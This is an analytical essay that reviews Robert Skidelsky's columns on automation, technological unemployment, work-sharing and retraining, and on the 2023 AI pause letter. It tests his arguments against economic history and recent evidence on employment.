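# Robert Skidelsky's Project Syndicate columns on AI, robots and the future of work

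## Skidelsky, Keynes and the fear that machines will take people's work

Robert Skidelsky (1939–2026) was a British economic historian, best known for his three-volume biography of the economist John Maynard Keynes. He taught at Warwick from 1978 until he retired in 2006, according to the University of Warwick's *Reflections on the life and work of Emeritus Professor Lord Skidelsky* (2026). He sat in the House of Lords from 1991, and from 2003 to 2024 he wrote a monthly column for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers around the world. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *In Memoriam*, Skidelsky was drawn to Keynes as a young researcher because Keynes insisted that people could solve unemployment. In a handful of the columns, Skidelsky asked whether people could still solve it once machines were able to do most of the work.

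AI was a sideline for him. The archive that Skidelsky kept on his own website holds twelve columns for 2023, and three of them concern AI. (In a fourth, a book review in October, he touched on "digital serfdom".) The other subjects that year included Nigel Farage's bank accounts and the Concert of Europe. These are the columns on machines, work and AI that matter most here:

- *Labor's Paradise Lost* (June 2012), on why Keynes's age of leisure never came
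- *The Rise of the Robots* (February 2013), on jobs running out and shorter hours
- *Death to Machines?* (February 2014), on the Luddites
- *Racing the Machine* (December 2017), on lost jobs and retraining
- *The AI Road to Serfdom?* (February 2019), on the wish for secure jobs and the dream of a life without toil
- *FrankenTech* (April 2023), on inventors who come to fear their inventions
- *Creeping Toward Dystopia* (May 2023), on AI and surveillance
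- *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (December 2023), on regulation and who gains from AI

### The Luddites and Ricardo

In 1811 and 1812, textile workers in the English Midlands and North smashed new machines that they said were taking away their wages and jobs. They called themselves Luddites after Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice said to have broken two knitting frames in a temper in 1779. The government sent in troops. By Skidelsky's account, more than a hundred Luddites were hanged or transported to Australia.

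Most economists of the time thought the Luddites were mistaken, for a reason that is still standard among economists. Under what they call the compensation argument, cheaper goods and higher incomes create new jobs to replace those lost to machines. The influential economist David Ricardo used stockings as an example. Suppose a better machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Half the stocking-makers lose their jobs. But the owner of the capital that paid them still wants a return on it, and since human wants beyond food have no obvious limit, he will hire the same number of people to make something else. Wages hold up, stockings get cheaper, and everyone gains, apart from the trouble of moving to new work.

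That account comes from Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he set it out as an opinion he had given up. In his counter-example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. He takes £2,000 as profit and starts again with £13,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. He is no poorer and takes his £2,000 as usual, but that leaves £5,500 for wages instead of £13,000. From then on the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to maintain his profit, so he has no reason to hire the others back.

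Ricardo recognized that he had wrongly assumed that whatever raises owners' income also raises the total product, out of which wages come. In the example, the owner's income stays the same while the total product halves. He therefore concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

He was not siding with the machine-breakers, though. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, and he thought that real inventions come gradually and mostly absorb new savings. Cheaper goods would let owners save more and so hire more workers later. A country that discouraged machinery would also drive its capital abroad, and that capital would then employ nobody at home. Skidelsky quoted the alarming part of the chapter and left out these caveats.

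Skidelsky also misdated the "prejudice and error" remark twice. In December 2023 he placed it in Ricardo's "1817 book". In 2014 he had correctly assigned it to the third edition, but he dated that edition to 1817 as well. The third edition came out in 1821, and its chapter on machinery was new. In 1817 Ricardo believed the opposite. Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* includes a letter in which he responded to an article of January 1820 by insisting that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour", and the editor thinks he had still not changed his mind that November. The error matters a little because Skidelsky has the Luddite movement at its peak between 1811 and 1817, so the wrong date suggests that Ricardo defended the workers while they were still smashing looms, when he actually came round after they had lost.

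The history of the handloom weavers gives some support to both arguments. One power loom could outproduce 10 to 20 people weaving at home, and the new factories had few jobs for them. In two Lancashire towns the weavers' family earnings fell by half in the five years from 1814, a figure that Knowable Magazine takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Some 250,000 handloom jobs disappeared between 1820 and 1860, as Skidelsky noted, but the country's population and real income per head both grew. This compensation took decades, and much of it went to people who had never been weavers.

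### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Skidelsky takes the term "technological unemployment" from Keynes (1930), whose *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* appeared at the start of the Great Depression. It means joblessness that arises because machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it. Keynes called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected compound growth to make the advanced countries between four and eight times richer within a hundred years. By then people would have met the needs they feel regardless of what their neighbours own, and they would prefer to spend their energy on other things. They would share the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". Keynes viewed this prospect with some dread, because the idle rich of his day had mostly made a mess of their leisure.

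Keynes called technological unemployment "temporary" because he expected people to want fewer hours of work. He was not relying on new jobs to absorb everyone for ever, so his view differs from the compensation argument.

Keynes's forecast for living standards in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* was "very much in the right ballpark", in the judgement of Bibow (2024), but most of the leisure he predicted has not come. The average working week in countries like Britain and the United States has fallen only from about 50 hours in 1929 to about 40. Skidelsky's main explanation, in 2012, was that the well-off had taken most of thirty years of productivity gains, so most people were not as rich as the averages implied. The timing fits this explanation, since by his account hours stopped falling in the early 1980s, around when the gains began going to the well-off. But he also blamed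 advertising and an endless appetite for consumption, which could explain the long hours by itself. Keynes recognised that people feel some needs only because satisfying them lifts them above others, and he conceded that such needs may be insatiable. If much of modern spending serves those needs, people will keep working long hours however fairly the gains are divided.

### The starting position of 2013

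In *The Rise of the Robots* Skidelsky granted that the fear of machines had faded for good reason, since new jobs had come with better pay and easier conditions. But he thought the fear must be right in the very long run: "Sooner or later, we will run ..." He offered no proof or date, and argued instead from a trend. Machines had moved from factories into shops (though he admitted that a self-service checkout mostly shifts work onto the customer), and he expected them to reach translation, data analysis and legal research. This undermined the usual advice to train people for better jobs, because those jobs might be the next to go.

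Skidelsky was unimpressed by the new occupations that optimists proposed, such as robot mechanics and big-data analysts. A handful of technicians, he argued, could replace a whole fleet of taxi drivers. He wrote that Twitter was worth $9 billion and employed 400 people, about as many as a medium-size carpet factory in Kidderminster. This is thin evidence against the compensation argument, in which new jobs appear wherever the customers and owners of the firm with the new technology spend their money, not necessarily at the firm itself. One company's payroll can't settle whether that happens.

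Skidelsky was more careful about the slump of the day, and said that automation had not caused the rise in unemployment since 2008. He worried about the unemployment left over after each recovery, which he believed had been climbing for 25 years. Britain had once thought 2% normal, but had lately counted 5%, at the top of an unsustainable boom, as a great achievement. He concluded that technological unemployment would "continue to rise", leaving out Keynes's word "temporary". As a forecast for the following years, this did badly, since British unemployment was below 4% by 2019. His claim about the very long run could still be true, but it is hard to disprove because it has no date.

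Skidelsky's answer was work-sharing, which means cutting everyone's hours instead of dismissing some workers. If a machine halved the labour needed, he argued, the same people could work half the time. The standard week could fall from 40 hours to 30, then to 20, then to ten, with each counting as a full-time job. For this to work, everyone would have to share in the gains from automation, most of which were going to the "rich and powerful".

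Nearly everything depends on that condition, as a worked example shows. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week at £10 an hour. They work 4,000 hours in total, and the weekly wage bill is £40,000. A machine then halves the labour needed to make the same output, leaving 2,000 hours of work. The employer can keep 50 people on 40 hours or all 100 on 20. At the old hourly rate, the wage bill is £20,000 either way, so the employer saves the same £20,000, less the cost of the machine. Work-sharing on these terms spreads the loss among the workers, so all 100 get £200 a week instead of 50 getting £400 and 50 getting nothing.

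For weekly pay to stay at £400, hourly pay has to double to £20. The wage bill is then back at £40,000, and the employer also has to pay for the machine. If the machine costs £5,000 a week, the most he can pay workers without losing money is £17.50 an hour, or £350 a week, and at that rate he gains nothing from the machine. Falling prices or a tax on someone else could make up the difference for the workers. To keep weekly pay the same as hours fall from 40, hourly pay must rise by a third at 30 hours, double at 20 and quadruple at ten.

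### Posner's objection

In 2012 Skidelsky and his son Edward, a philosopher, published *How Much Is Enough?*. The book argued that people in rich countries work too much and miss the good life as a result. It proposed an unconditional income or a capital grant for everyone, a progressive tax on consumption, and an end to tax relief on advertising. Richard Posner, a judge on the US Court of Appeals, disliked the book in his New York Times review, which is also available in Business Standard as *Working 9 to 12*. He assumed that hourly pay would not rise to make up for shorter hours, and argued that people who worked half the hours would have half the income. They could not afford the travel, restaurants and sport that make free time pleasant, so they would "brawl, steal, overeat, drink and sleep late". He added that workers would pick up skills more slowly, and asked readers to imagine a society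 whose police and paramedics worked 20 hours a week.

Skidelsky and Skidelsky (2012) replied in a letter to the editor, *Leisure Time*, pointing out that most Europeans work fewer hours than Americans and that the French, Germans and Dutch do not live notably worse than people in Chicago. They wrote that Posner could not infer what Americans want from their behaviour when 50 million of them were poor and all of them were bombarded with advertising. They added that the book was about what is worth wanting, which Posner had not addressed.

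Posner overstated his point about money. By his own figure, American output per head had grown almost sixfold since 1930, so half of it would still be nearly three times the 1930 level, and Americans in 1930 already had cinemas and baseball. The comparison with Europe helps the Skidelskys less than they supposed, because Europeans work fewer hours than Americans but still far more than half as many.

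The letter does not discuss the police, who are a harder case. Work-sharing starts from a machine that halves the labour a job needs, and no machine had done that for a night patrol. If 100 nurses are added to the example's 100 factory workers, the factory now needs 2,000 hours a week and the hospital still needs 4,000, which comes to 30 hours each for 200 people. But at 30 hours the hospital needs 133 nurses, so 33 factory workers have to become nurses. When automation is uneven, even a modest cut in everyone's hours depends on the retraining that Skidelsky doubted.

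### Second thoughts about the Luddites

In 2013 Skidelsky dismissed the Luddites, writing that repelling the machine was "all that the Luddites could imagine". A year later, in *Death to Machines?*, he was more sympathetic and credited them with arguing "the case for skill against cheapness". He wrote that the most thoughtful Luddites had understood that consumption depends on real income, so driving down wages eventually destroys businesses too, and that the market would not fix this on its own. He thought the Luddites were wrong on many points, but that "perhaps they deserve more than a footnote".

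He also stated the pessimists' case more exactly than before. If a machine costs $5 an hour and a worker who produces the same amount costs $10, employers will switch to machines until the wage has fallen to $5. As machines improve, the wage keeps falling towards zero. This did not happen in the industrial age, and he explained why. Machines made goods cheaper, which raised what wages could buy. Higher productivity let employers pay more, often because unions pressed them to. Workers could also usually still do things that machines could not.

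He thought this last condition was failing. Wages had been falling as a share of national income for 30 years, and he attributed this to computers, which had become close substitutes for people across much of the service economy. He gave Walmart and Amazon as examples, but no figures for either. A falling wage share would follow from his argument, but weaker unions would also cause one, and he had just listed union pressure among the things that used to keep wages up.

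Skidelsky's remedy also became less certain. In 2013 he asked for "a revolution in social thinking" to make more leisure possible. In 2014 he still thought that saving labour should inspire hope, but added that "in our kind of society, there are no mechanisms for converting redundancy into leisure". He argued for shorter hours again in 2019, and by the end of 2023 he was recommending what he called neo-Luddism.

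## The columns of 2017 to 2019 on lost jobs, retraining and shorter hours

By December 2017, when Skidelsky returned to the subject, consultants and think tanks were regularly forecasting how many jobs robots would take. They usually recommended upskilling, or retraining workers for jobs that machines could not yet do. Skidelsky spent much of the next two years arguing that this would not be enough.

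### McKinsey's forecast

In *Racing The Machine*, which Social Europe republished, Skidelsky answered a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. McKinsey estimated that machines could in theory already do about 50% of the world's work, measured in time, but that employers would automate at most 30% by 2030. Its midpoint forecasts ranged from 9% for India to 26% for Japan, with the United States at 23%. It expected 400 million to 800 million people to need new occupations by 2030.

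Those percentages are shares of working time, not of jobs. McKinsey thought machines could take over fewer than 5% of occupations completely, but they could do at least 30% of the tasks in 60% of all occupations. A secretary who no longer has to file documents still has a job, although her employer may need fewer secretaries.

Skidelsky called the report "invaluable" and did not dispute its numbers, but he worried about the difference between displacement and replacement. Displaced workers can find other jobs, but replaced workers find that machines do those too. If robots could replace people, he saw no point at which the labour market would settle down "until the human race itself becomes redundant". McKinsey, by contrast, expected full employment in the advanced economies by 2030, perhaps after a period of higher unemployment and lower wages, provided that governments invested in training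 on the scale of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Europe after 1945.

Skidelsky had three objections, one of which was that the transition could be rougher than earlier ones. Companies now invent and spread technology faster, he argued, so people would lose jobs before new ones appeared. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, a few paragraphs earlier, that McKinsey's rate of job displacement was "not far out of line with previous periods". If displacement will be much faster than before, McKinsey's figures are too low, and he gave no reason to think they are.

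He also complained that McKinsey wanted everyone to share in rising productivity but ignored that a small minority had taken most of the recent gains. Workers can choose between more pay and more leisure only if the gains reach them. His 2013 work-sharing proposal depended on the same condition.

His last objection was that McKinsey confused doing something more efficiently with doing it better. A nursing home that swaps its night staff for sensors may look after each resident more cheaply, but the residents may not be better off. This objection would stand even if everyone stayed in work, so it can't be answered with a jobs forecast. The economist Diane Coyle makes a related complaint in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She says that almost all economic studies of AI are about how far it will raise productivity, and few are about what the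 higher productivity will be for.

### Slowing automation down

In *Automation and American leadership* (2018), Skidelsky attacked a report by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. By his account, the report argued that the United States had to embrace automation or lose its best workers to foreign competitors and its world leadership to China. It recommended training for particular jobs, and benefits that workers could keep when they changed employers. Skidelsky thought these proposals responded to insecure work "by making people more precarious".

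He did agree with them that people would accept automation only if there was full employment. They calculated that the American economy had been at full employment 30% of the time since 1980, compared with 70% between the late 1940s and 1980. But he thought they offered only the policies that had produced this record.

Skidelsky concluded that if the goal is for everyone to benefit, "some slowdown of globalization and automation is inescapable". He held that every citizen had a right not to be left too far behind, and he would not give up that right for "largely bogus calculations" about American leadership. He offered no calculation of his own and did not say which machines he would delay, for how long, or by what means.

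He said a little more a week later in a Vienna lecture, *Will the population become redundant?*, arguing that governments should match the pace of change to society's ability to absorb it. He also quoted Ricardo's warning about capital going abroad and noticed that the Council was making much the same argument two centuries later, but he didn't answer it.

There is a stronger case for slowing automation than the one he made, because employers can phase out a trade without dismissing anyone if they do it slowly enough. Suppose a trade employs 100,000 people, of whom 4,000 retire each year. If employers automate it evenly over 25 years, they can avoid dismissals by not replacing the people who retire. If they automate it in five years, only 20,000 people retire in that time, and the other 80,000 lose their jobs.

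But delay also has an economic cost. Suppose automation would raise economic growth from 1% a year to 2%. After ten years, national income would be about 22% higher instead of about 10%, and the government could use part of the difference to support the 80,000. Skidelsky asked for income guarantees and a fairer division of the gains in the Vienna lecture. If governments provided those, a slowdown would not be "inescapable". He could fairly reply that governments rarely compensate the losers properly, but he would need to explain how a government too weak to tax the winners could slow their use of machines.

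Slow growth can leave people behind too. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, told the World Economic Forum (2026) that without growth people can raise their living standards only at someone else's expense, and that this makes politics more bitter.

### The chess novice and the economist

In *The AI Road to Serfdom?* (February 2019), Skidelsky presented the dispute over wages as a conversation. Most economists, he wrote, think people who fear machines are like novice chess players, who see only the first move. They see weavers losing their jobs to power looms but miss the cheaper goods and new jobs that follow, according to the compensation argument. On this view, falling prices raise real wages without help from unions or minimum wages.

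Skidelsky noticed that this works only if money wages hold up. He had the novice ask whether more and more people would compete for the remaining jobs and push pay down if automation spread to one industry after another.

Suppose a worker earns £500 a week and spends all of it. Automation cuts prices by 10%, so the same goods cost her £450. If competition for work has meanwhile cut her pay by 15%, to £425, her real pay has fallen by about 5.6%. If her pay has fallen by only 5%, to £475, her real pay has risen by about 5.6%. The novice and the economist can therefore agree on how the process works and still disagree about the result, which depends on whether wages fall faster than prices, and Skidelsky had no figures to settle that.

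The economist's next answer is that machines will complement people instead of replacing them, just as a person with a good computer could beat the best computer at chess. Skidelsky had already objected in Vienna that he saw no reason why human mental capacity should grow as fast as that of machines. He thought a minority would keep up but a "substantial fraction" would not.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, gave a more detailed account of which jobs would survive. Programmers can write rules for routine work such as bookkeeping, so computers replace people in the middle of the skill range. They find it much harder to write rules for running a company or cleaning a hotel room. Demand therefore rises for highly skilled workers, whom computers make more productive, while low-skilled jobs stay roughly as they were. The economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning called the two surviving groups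 "lovely jobs" and "lousy jobs".

Skidelsky accepted this pattern and argued that the people in the middle would compete for the lousy jobs, driving down the pay, until they had retrained for the lovely ones. He feared a future that he said science fiction writers had already imagined, in which a few rich owners enjoy the services of a "minimally-paid majority". In 2013 he had worried that jobs would run out, but in this future almost everyone could have a job and most people would be badly paid.

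American wages have not gone that way so far. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), compares pay in 2019 and 2024. Average pay rose by 36% for dishwashers and 35% for maids and housekeeping cleaners, while consumer prices rose by about 23%. Skidelsky was describing what would happen once large numbers of displaced workers arrived in these jobs, and employers in those years were often short of staff, so the figures don't refute him. But they do mean that his low-paid majority was still a conjecture in 2024.

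### Leisure and the "upskilling mirage"

Skidelsky's next Project Syndicate column on the subject was *The good life after work* (2019). It appeared between February and mid-May, since his own list places it after *The AI Road to Serfdom?* and Social Europe republished it on 15 May. He asked why economists who promise people a choice between work and leisure never expect the time for leisure to arrive. He answered that they assume human wants are insatiable, so there is always more to produce.

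He thought people could escape this by separating needs from wants, and means from ends. Bodily needs are fixed, but advertisers can keep creating new wants. Machines and their products are means to human wellbeing, so people have to decide what wellbeing is before they can tell whether they have enough.

This fills a gap in his case for shorter hours but supports it less than he hoped. He mentioned the optimists' prediction that a richer and older population would require "ever-larger armies" of carers and nurses. Care in old age is clearly a bodily need, so a society could give up every want created by advertisers and still have more of this work to do each year.

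In *Economic possibilities for ourselves* (December 2019), whose title plays on that of Keynes's essay, Skidelsky conceded that robots were not yet the main cause of insecure work. Western companies had so far cut costs mostly by moving jobs to countries with cheaper labour. But he also wrote that automation had pushed more workers "into less-skilled jobs" and that the mere possibility of automation might be holding wages down. He offered no evidence for either claim.

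Most of the column is about retraining. Skidelsky argued that teaching people new skills would "inevitably" take longer than automating the economy, even if forecasts of automation were greatly exaggerated, and that many people would be out of work or short of work in the meantime. "Inevitably" is too strong. When employers automate a trade over 25 years, nobody needs retraining, because the workers retire and young people train for something else.

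Skidelsky was more persuasive about what the retraining consisted of. Its advocates often meant teaching people to code, and he borrowed the technology writer James Bridle's objection that learning to program a system does not teach people who designed it or for what purpose. He also criticized an article in which the co-founder of an augmented-reality company promised retrained workers "meaningful jobs" without mentioning their pay. He later made the case at greater length in his book *The Machine Age*. Bardalai (2024) had reservations about the book but thought its section on work was the strongest.

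Skidelsky thought that both those who expected better jobs and those who expected mass redundancy had forgotten that machines could let everyone work less. "Full employment need not mean full-time employment," he wrote. He cited surveys in which people in most developed countries said they would like shorter hours, and might even accept less pay in return. As in 2013, he did not explain how to stop a small minority from taking most of the gains.

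### New tasks

The best reply to Skidelsky is that companies also use new technology to create new kinds of work. This goes beyond the compensation argument, in which the new jobs may all be of existing kinds. Broady and colleagues credit the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with the formal version of this reply. Automation displaces people from some tasks and new tasks bring them back into production, so the demand for labour depends on which happens faster. If machines take over 20 tasks, people have more to do if they gain 25 new tasks of the same size, and less if they gain only ten.

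Frey gave the World Economic Forum a historical version of the argument. He said that if automation were all that had happened since 1800, the world would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, antibiotics or computers, and that most of the growth came from these new things.

Skidelsky knew this argument. In the Vienna lecture he distinguished inventions that make existing goods with less labour from those that produce new goods, and said the effect on jobs depends partly on the balance between them. He left this distinction out of the columns, but in December 2019 he included an answer to the argument from the writer Martin Ford, who expects new industries to be built around information technology from the start and so to employ few people. Autor has moved some way towards this view. According to Broady and colleagues, he argued in 2022 that digital technology may no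 longer be creating new tasks as quickly as before.

### Where the 9% and the 47% come from

In February 2019 Skidelsky wrote that estimates of job losses "in the near future" ranged from 9% to 47%, without naming a source for either. The higher figure is from a 2013 working paper by Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. They used a statistical model to estimate the probability that computers could take over the work in each of 702 American occupations. They classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk, and these accounted for about 47% of jobs.

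The lower figure matches a 2016 study for the OECD by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who estimated that about 9% of jobs in 21 rich countries were at high risk of automation. They looked at the tasks individual workers said they did, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. Two bookkeepers may have the same job title, but a machine cannot easily take over the whole job of one who spends half her time advising clients.

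Looking back in 2023, Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, rejected the method of counting the tasks that machines can do. They pointed out that lamplighters disappeared because engineers changed the way streets were lit, not because anyone built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. This is a good objection, but it doesn't make 47% a sound forecast. Both figures estimate what machines could do, and Skidelsky was wrong to present them as estimates of jobs about to disappear.

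Broady and colleagues checked the 2013 risk scores against what happened to 70 American occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. The high-risk group included both the biggest fall, 51% for telemarketers, and the biggest rise, 131% for models, whose jobs Frey and Osborne had singled out as at risk. The averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size, and without models the high-risk group would also have lost about 6%. The scores helped to separate shrinking occupations from growing ones, but the losses were far below 47%, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period.

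Frey and Osborne's list of safe jobs has proved less accurate. In 2013 they put journalists, scientists and software engineers at low risk. In 2023 they accepted that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, had widened what machines could do, but they suspected that language models were already close to their limit. They were wrong. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI's scores on software-engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024.

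### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some of the most detailed evidence on what has happened since. They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations while growing by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the first group 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second. In the data to July 2025, the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among experienced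 workers.

The authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, part of it began before ChatGPT, and it is wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do their work rather than to help them with it.

If AI is the cause, the results support parts of Skidelsky's argument and weaken others. He expected competition for jobs to push wages down, but the authors find that employers have adjusted how many people they employ rather than basic pay. They have done this mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing staff. This is close to the opposite of work-sharing, because people with full-time jobs keep them while newcomers go without work.

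The results also support his doubts about retraining, at least in coding. The young workers losing ground are in jobs that depend on codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and textbooks. People who followed the 2019 advice to learn to program were training for work that AI would soon do.

Forecasts of AI's effects on work still vary widely. Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, reports that OpenAI's economists put 18% of American jobs at relatively high risk in the near term, and expect reorganisation or growth in these jobs more often than outright losses. Anthropic, another AI company, has published a set of scenarios, which are not predictions. Coyle notes that the most extreme combines economic growth of 15.4% a year with 12% unemployment. Both companies sell the technology they are assessing.

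Frey now worries that AI will do too little for growth. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey 2026), he argues that workers will lose much of the time AI saves them to checking its output, which he calls the "verification tax". He cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff about 14% more productive, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they used AI. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and today's are far better, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to the present. Frey's argument that someone has to answer for mistakes doesn't depend on that figure.

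Frey also warns that if firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI can write the first draft, they will eventually run short of people who know enough to check the drafts. Skidelsky's case against upskilling was that courses would take too long. Frey's warning raises another problem, because people learn much of a profession in their first job, and a course is little use if nobody will then hire them.

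## The columns of spring 2023 on tech leaders, the AI boom and surveillance

Skidelsky returned to AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and wrote about the people who build it and the governments that use it. He had mostly stopped asking what machines would do to jobs.

The spring 2023 columns partly continued an earlier interest. Skidelsky had ended *The AI Road to Serfdom?* (2019) by declaring that robots endangered "humanity itself" rather than jobs. Over the next three years he wrote mainly about the pandemic, the British economy and the war in Ukraine, but he kept reading about machines. Two of the three books he recommended in an early 2020 interview, Project Syndicate's *Robert Skidelsky Says More…*, were a novel about a robot servant and a history of robots in ancient myth. In *Mind the Policy Gaps* (2022), though, he did not yet count AI among the great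 dangers, which he listed as climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics.

Skidelsky came to surveillance through a British bill on public protest. In the House of Lords in November 2022, he objected that it would let police search people without suspicion, a power borrowed from anti-terrorist law, in case they were carrying a paintbrush. In *The Return of Thoughtcrime* (January 2023), which did not mention ChatGPT, he added that police forces were using data and AI to predict who would commit crimes, and that an "appearance of scientific impartiality" could remove any limit on such policing.

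### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called for every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Elon Musk was among the signatories.

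In *FrankenTech* (2023), Skidelsky compared Musk to Victor Frankenstein, the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel who creates a living being that turns on him. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, and his company Neuralink was putting chips in the brains of pigs and monkeys, hoping to one day produce "superhuman cognition" in people. OpenAI's ChatGPT had now apparently caused panic among Musk and other "former AI evangelists".

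The comparison with Frankenstein gets the order of events wrong for Musk. Frankenstein is horrified only once his creature is alive, but Musk was calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, a year before he helped to found OpenAI.

Skidelsky then listed six of the seven proposals in the institute's policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), leaving out measures against leaks of AI models. The proposals included having outside auditors certify powerful systems, making developers liable for the harm their systems caused, and setting up an AI agency in each country. The institute also wanted more money for safety research and standards for identifying AI-generated content.

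The remaining proposal, on computing power, matters most for a pause because it offers a way to enforce one. Training a leading model in 2023 took thousands of specialized chips running for months. Governments could therefore monitor data centres and refuse a developer that much computing power until it had completed a risk assessment. The institute also suggested that the chips' built-in software could alert regulators to an unauthorized training run.

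Skidelsky did not say whether he liked these ideas. He thought that conflict between the great powers made global standards "highly unlikely", that tech leaders probably could not grasp the ethics of what they were making, and that nobody knew what a pause would mean in practice.

The institute had already answered the last complaint almost three weeks before his column. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that a pause could cover training runs above a set amount of computation. The institute also shared his distrust of tech leaders. It wrote in the letter that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and that independent experts should oversee the safety rules.

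The letter's signatories included over 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives, by the Future of Life Institute's count, though Skidelsky described them simply as "hundreds of tech leaders". The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Musk had helped to fund the institute, but even if his motives were doubtful, that would not make the proposal bad.

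Skidelsky was right that the letter would not produce a pause. By the end of May the Future of Life Institute itself saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Still, it is odd that he gave the idea so little attention. In 2018 he had called some slowdown of automation "inescapable" without saying how a government might achieve it, whereas the letter's proposal included a mechanism.

### Sincere, or jockeying for position?

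Skidelsky closed the column by asking whether the signatories were sincere or "merely jockeying for position". He noted that Musk was reportedly working on a competitor to OpenAI. Musk had already incorporated that company, xAI, on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter came out. He announced it in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Musk could have done all this without breaking the terms of the letter. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own tests. The terms suited a newcomer, because the leader would have had to stop while everyone behind it could carry on and close the gap. The institute had argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but xAI, starting from nothing, needed only about four months to build a model that it rated above GPT-3.5, which ran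 the free version of ChatGPT.

Even so, a person can sincerely want a pause and go on building AI. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each laboratory scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and score 1, although an agreement they could both trust would give them 3 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies. A cynic would have founded xAI, but someone who was worried about AI and expected nobody else to stop might have done so too.

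A company that slows down alone gives better evidence of sincerity, because in the example it does worse by pausing. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced a passage in which Amodei called this a substantial delay in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

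That is a real sacrifice, and it is hard to explain as mere jockeying. But the delay is short, about a quarter of the six months that the pause letter had asked for. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, later voiced a suspicion like Skidelsky's about another Anthropic proposal for slowing AI down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

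Skidelsky's doubts about agreement between rivals have held up better than his doubts about motives. After earlier temporary slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Some OpenAI researchers signed a 2026 petition that, according to *How to pace the US frontier* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for government support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. More than three years after Skidelsky complained that nobody knew what a pause would involve, people who wanted one were still asking for the tools to carry it out.

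### Did ChatGPT pass the Turing test?

In the same column Skidelsky wrote that ChatGPT "passes the Turing test". In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Skidelsky's evidence was a single essay by ChatGPT. A philosopher friend had asked it whether there was a distinctively female style in moral philosophy and sent the answer to colleagues. One found it "uncannily human", if trite, and better than many students' work. But she seems to have known that a machine wrote it. She also had no human answer to compare it with and no chance to ask a follow-up question.

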